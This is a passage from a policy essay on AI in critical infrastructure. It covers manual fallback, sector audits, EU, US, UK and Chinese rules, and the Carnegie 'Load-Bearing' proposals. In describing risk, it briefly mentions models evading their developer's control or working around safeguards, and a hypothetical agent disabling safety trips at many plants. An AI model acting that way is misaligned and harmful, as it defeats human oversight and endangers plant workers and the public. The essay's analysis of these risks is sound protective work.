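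Where a process is slow enough for people to control, rehearsed manual operation protects against more causes of failure than any other measure, because a practised crew can run the plant by hand whatever disabled the model. A written plan to "switch to manual" is little evidence that staff can do it. The essay *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* lists signs of a real fallback: the plant has defined when the AI must hand over and who can disconnect it, staff have practised the procedure, and managers have watched them keep the system within its limits without AI. CISA similarly tells operators to set performance and safety thresholds for leaving AI control, and to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

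Practicing manual operation reduces production only slightly. A plant that runs four of its 1,100 shifts a year by hand, at 85% of normal output, loses about 0.05% of its annual production. Keeping enough trained people costs much more. A company that drills one plant at a time can miss a shortage of these people, because every plant's plan may rely on the same standby team. It can check for this on paper by working out who would go where if every site called for help at once.

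### Auditing a whole sector

A sector-wide audit could show how much a sector's installations have in common, which none of these measures does. It would combine a register with a shared test. Each operator would register its model, the base model behind it, the cloud service and the source of updates. For the test, an independent laboratory would run every supplier's controller through a simulator, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and count how many failed together.

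An audit shows where other protections are needed, though it doesn't prevent failures by itself. If an audit found that 60% of a region's kilns used one base model and failed in the same power dip, the regulator could require run-time monitors at those kilns or require their suppliers to correct the fault. The regulator could also warn the grid operator how much demand might disappear in such a dip.

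The main drawbacks are the cost of the simulators and the need for access to commercial secrets, which means suppliers would have to trust the laboratory. The register would also attract attackers, since it would show them which component to target for the greatest effect. The test would need repeating after major updates because earlier results may not apply to the updated models.

### Whom the rules bind

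Several governments have written rules or guidance relevant to these measures. The European dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Who has duties | Date | Unit of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: safety components in utilities and road traffic | Suppliers and users of the AI | 2 December 2027 | One AI system |
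| EU AI Act: safety components in products such as medical devices | Suppliers and users of the AI | 2 August 2028 | One AI system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | One type of machine |
| CISA guidance | Nobody; advice to operators | December 2025 | One operator's systems |
| US rules on changing AI medical devices | Manufacturers | In force | One type of device |
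| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nobody; advice to developers and regulators | September 2025 | One application, including how widely people use it |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | January 2026 | One developer's models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | One developer's models |

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It sets requirements on data, documentation, robustness and human oversight for suppliers of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen note that oversight can include limits that the AI system cannot override, which is close to what a run-time monitor provides.

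The July 2026 amendment narrows what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, products intended solely for purposes such as automation or improving performance have no safety function. However, the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. A model that controls a burner could therefore be a safety component even if the supplier sells it only to save fuel. The owner of a plant with an independent trip could argue that the model's failure endangers nobody. Regulators and courts have not yet settled when that argument is valid.

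The definition concerns danger to people and property, so a fault that safely stops a thousand dryers may fall outside it. The AI Act comes closest to covering a fleet by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. A supplier with a thousand customers could notice the same fault at many of them. But two suppliers who built on the same base model would each see only the faults at their own customers, so the authorities would have to connect their reports.

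The European Union also lets a supplier keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it has lawfully sold at least one unit of that type before those duties apply and does not significantly change the design. This avoids costly recertification of products that already work. But it also rewards suppliers for selling many copies of an old design, and a significant safety improvement would end the exemption.

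A separate part of the AI Act covers the "systemic risk" of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that this threshold may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and include large models that few institutions depend on. The EU's law on online platforms instead bases its threshold on the number of users, with extra duties starting at 45 million a month. A similar test for industrial AI could count the sites or the megawatts that one model controls.

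The Machinery Regulation, which covers equipment such as the milk dryer, applies from 20 January 2027, according to AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration contractors. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. After lobbying by the German chancellor, the July amendment moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The European Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general safety requirements apply in the meantime, although no harmonised machinery standards for AI exist yet. Manufacturers must therefore make machines safe from January 2027, but with less guidance on how to show that a learned component is safe.

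CISA's guidance is the most practical of these documents for a plant operator. It recommends that operators be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. But operators don't have to follow the guidance, and it addresses each operator's own systems, not the resources they share. Ten utilities could all follow it and still name the same emergency contractor in their plans, and that contractor might not be able to help them all at once.

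Since a 2022 change in US law, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and its likely effects. The manufacturer can then release updates that fit the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should also state whether an update will go to all devices or differ between sites, so the agency can question a release that would reach every hospital at once. But each plan covers only one manufacturer's device, so it doesn't show whether competing devices share a base model.

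China's Framework 2.0 is the only one of these documents that directly warns of defects spreading from open-weight base models. It also grades AI risks on five levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the grade depends on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Counting scale is a step towards assessing risk across a whole fleet, since the same kiln model could receive a higher grade in 2,000 plants than in two. The effect depends on what each grade requires, which sector regulators would have to decide.

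Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this voluntary guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after releasing it, the standards committee TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grades. The framework also proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These could stop a runaway system, but one button that switches off a model at every power station would be a common cause of failure.

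### Frontier laws and the companies in between

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models, so a cement works that installs a model has no duties under either law. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

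The laws also target different harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight or evading its developer's control. A general agent that disabled safety trips at many plants might meet the definition, but a bad update that stopped every kiln for a week probably would not, no matter how much production was lost.

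These laws can still help plants indirectly. If a developer finds that its model tends to work around safeguards, a public report would warn everyone who has built on it. But a supplier usually adapts the model for the plant, and neither law requires that supplier to pass the warning on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that nobody in such a chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's limits, the supplier chooses how to fit it to the job, and the user knows where it will run, so a duty on only one of them would leave out what the others know. Suppliers are also often smaller and less technically able than developers.

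### How finance supervises shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further in addressing shared dependence. Under British rules, a firm must identify its important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, called an *impact tolerance*, and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. For example, a bank might decide that customers must never be without payments for more than a day. It would then have to consider what would happen if its AI supplier disappeared, however accurate and fair the AI is.

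The length of an outage alone is a poor measure of failure for a learned model, because the model can keep running while its output is wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes a lending model whose decisions gradually get worse as a firm takes on a new type of customer. The model still answers on time, so every monitor shows normal service. The paper proposes deciding in advance what level of error counts as a failure. A grid operator could, for example, count two hours of demand forecasts that are 5% wrong as an outage, even if the software never stops.

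No bank can see how many others depend on its supplier, so regulators also look at suppliers directly. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then set rules for that supplier, even though it isn't a bank.

The EU has had a similar regime since January 2025 under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

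The approach would probably transfer best to electricity. A country has relatively few large grid and power companies, regulators already oversee them, and a failure at one can spread to others. A regulator could ask each company to list its AI suppliers and base models, then limit how much generation or demand one model may control. Hospitals could adopt impact tolerances too. An emergency department might have to show that it can treat 80% of its usual number of patients without AI for three days.

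The case is weaker for most factories. They are numerous and often small, and they rarely share a regulator with the power to ask about suppliers. When one factory stops, the loss usually falls on its owner. Exceptions would include factories that make most of a country's insulin or infant formula, where a shared fault could cause a shortage.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way. A regulator can supervise a cloud provider because the provider has contracts with banks and can change the service for all of them. If 800 hospitals run private copies of a downloaded model, its developer may have no contract with them and no way to correct their copies. The regulator would instead have to supervise the firms that install and maintain the model, but some hospitals do that work themselves.

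In 2024 PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, recommended minimum delivery levels for essential services, similar to impact tolerances. It also proposed a national observatory to study weaknesses in infrastructure, which could keep the kind of register that a sector-wide audit needs. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argues for designating AI infrastructure as its own critical sector. Designation would improve coordination between the government and AI companies, but would not by itself require factories or hospitals to keep a fallback.

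### The Carnegie proposals and the cost of delay

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) call for American infrastructure to adopt established resilience practices for AI now. Their advice is for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, and they believe much of it would apply abroad. The proposals draw on how industries have managed the risks of earlier technologies, and so don't depend on a new science of AI safety.

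The paper's main argument is that operators should act before AI is part of every important process, because changing course later may be too expensive. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper argues that AI is repeating this pattern with more at stake, because a failed control system can cut off water or power. It also predicts that AI will replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. AI could also be harder to restore after a blackout than other software, because it depends on power, water and telecommunications, which increasingly depend on AI.

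The argument is strongest for protections that are hard to add later. It is easier to separate a safety trip from the AI network while engineers are designing the plant, and to train a manual crew while experienced operators still work there. The argument is weaker for staged updates, which a supplier can introduce at any time. Early rules can also be wrong. The EU had to rewrite its definition of a safety component before the duties that depend on it took effect.

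The main objection to such duties is that they delay useful systems, such as the breast screening software tested in Sweden. The EU's experience partly supports this objection. Its legislators postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready, and acknowledged that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. Pendleton and colleagues reply that AI's benefits may not last without resilience. This is plausible for a power grid, but it does not show that every duty justifies the burden it imposes.

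Regulation can also make correlated failure worse. If certification costs €500,000, a supplier with 5,000 customers pays €100 per customer, while one with 50 pays €10,000. The small supplier may leave the market, and its customers will then probably buy the same product as everyone else. The EU tries to reduce this effect with lighter treatment for smaller companies. Requirements that grew with the number of sites a supplier serves would reduce it more, because the strictest ones would apply to the suppliers whose faults could do the most damage.

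Some measures slow adoption much more than others. Telling a regulator which base model a product uses takes little time, and a staged update usually adds days or weeks. Requiring every site to keep enough staff to run it manually could cancel the savings that made the AI worth buying. That expense is easier to justify in an emergency department than in a milk-drying plant, where a run-time monitor and a separate automatic shutdown may be enough.
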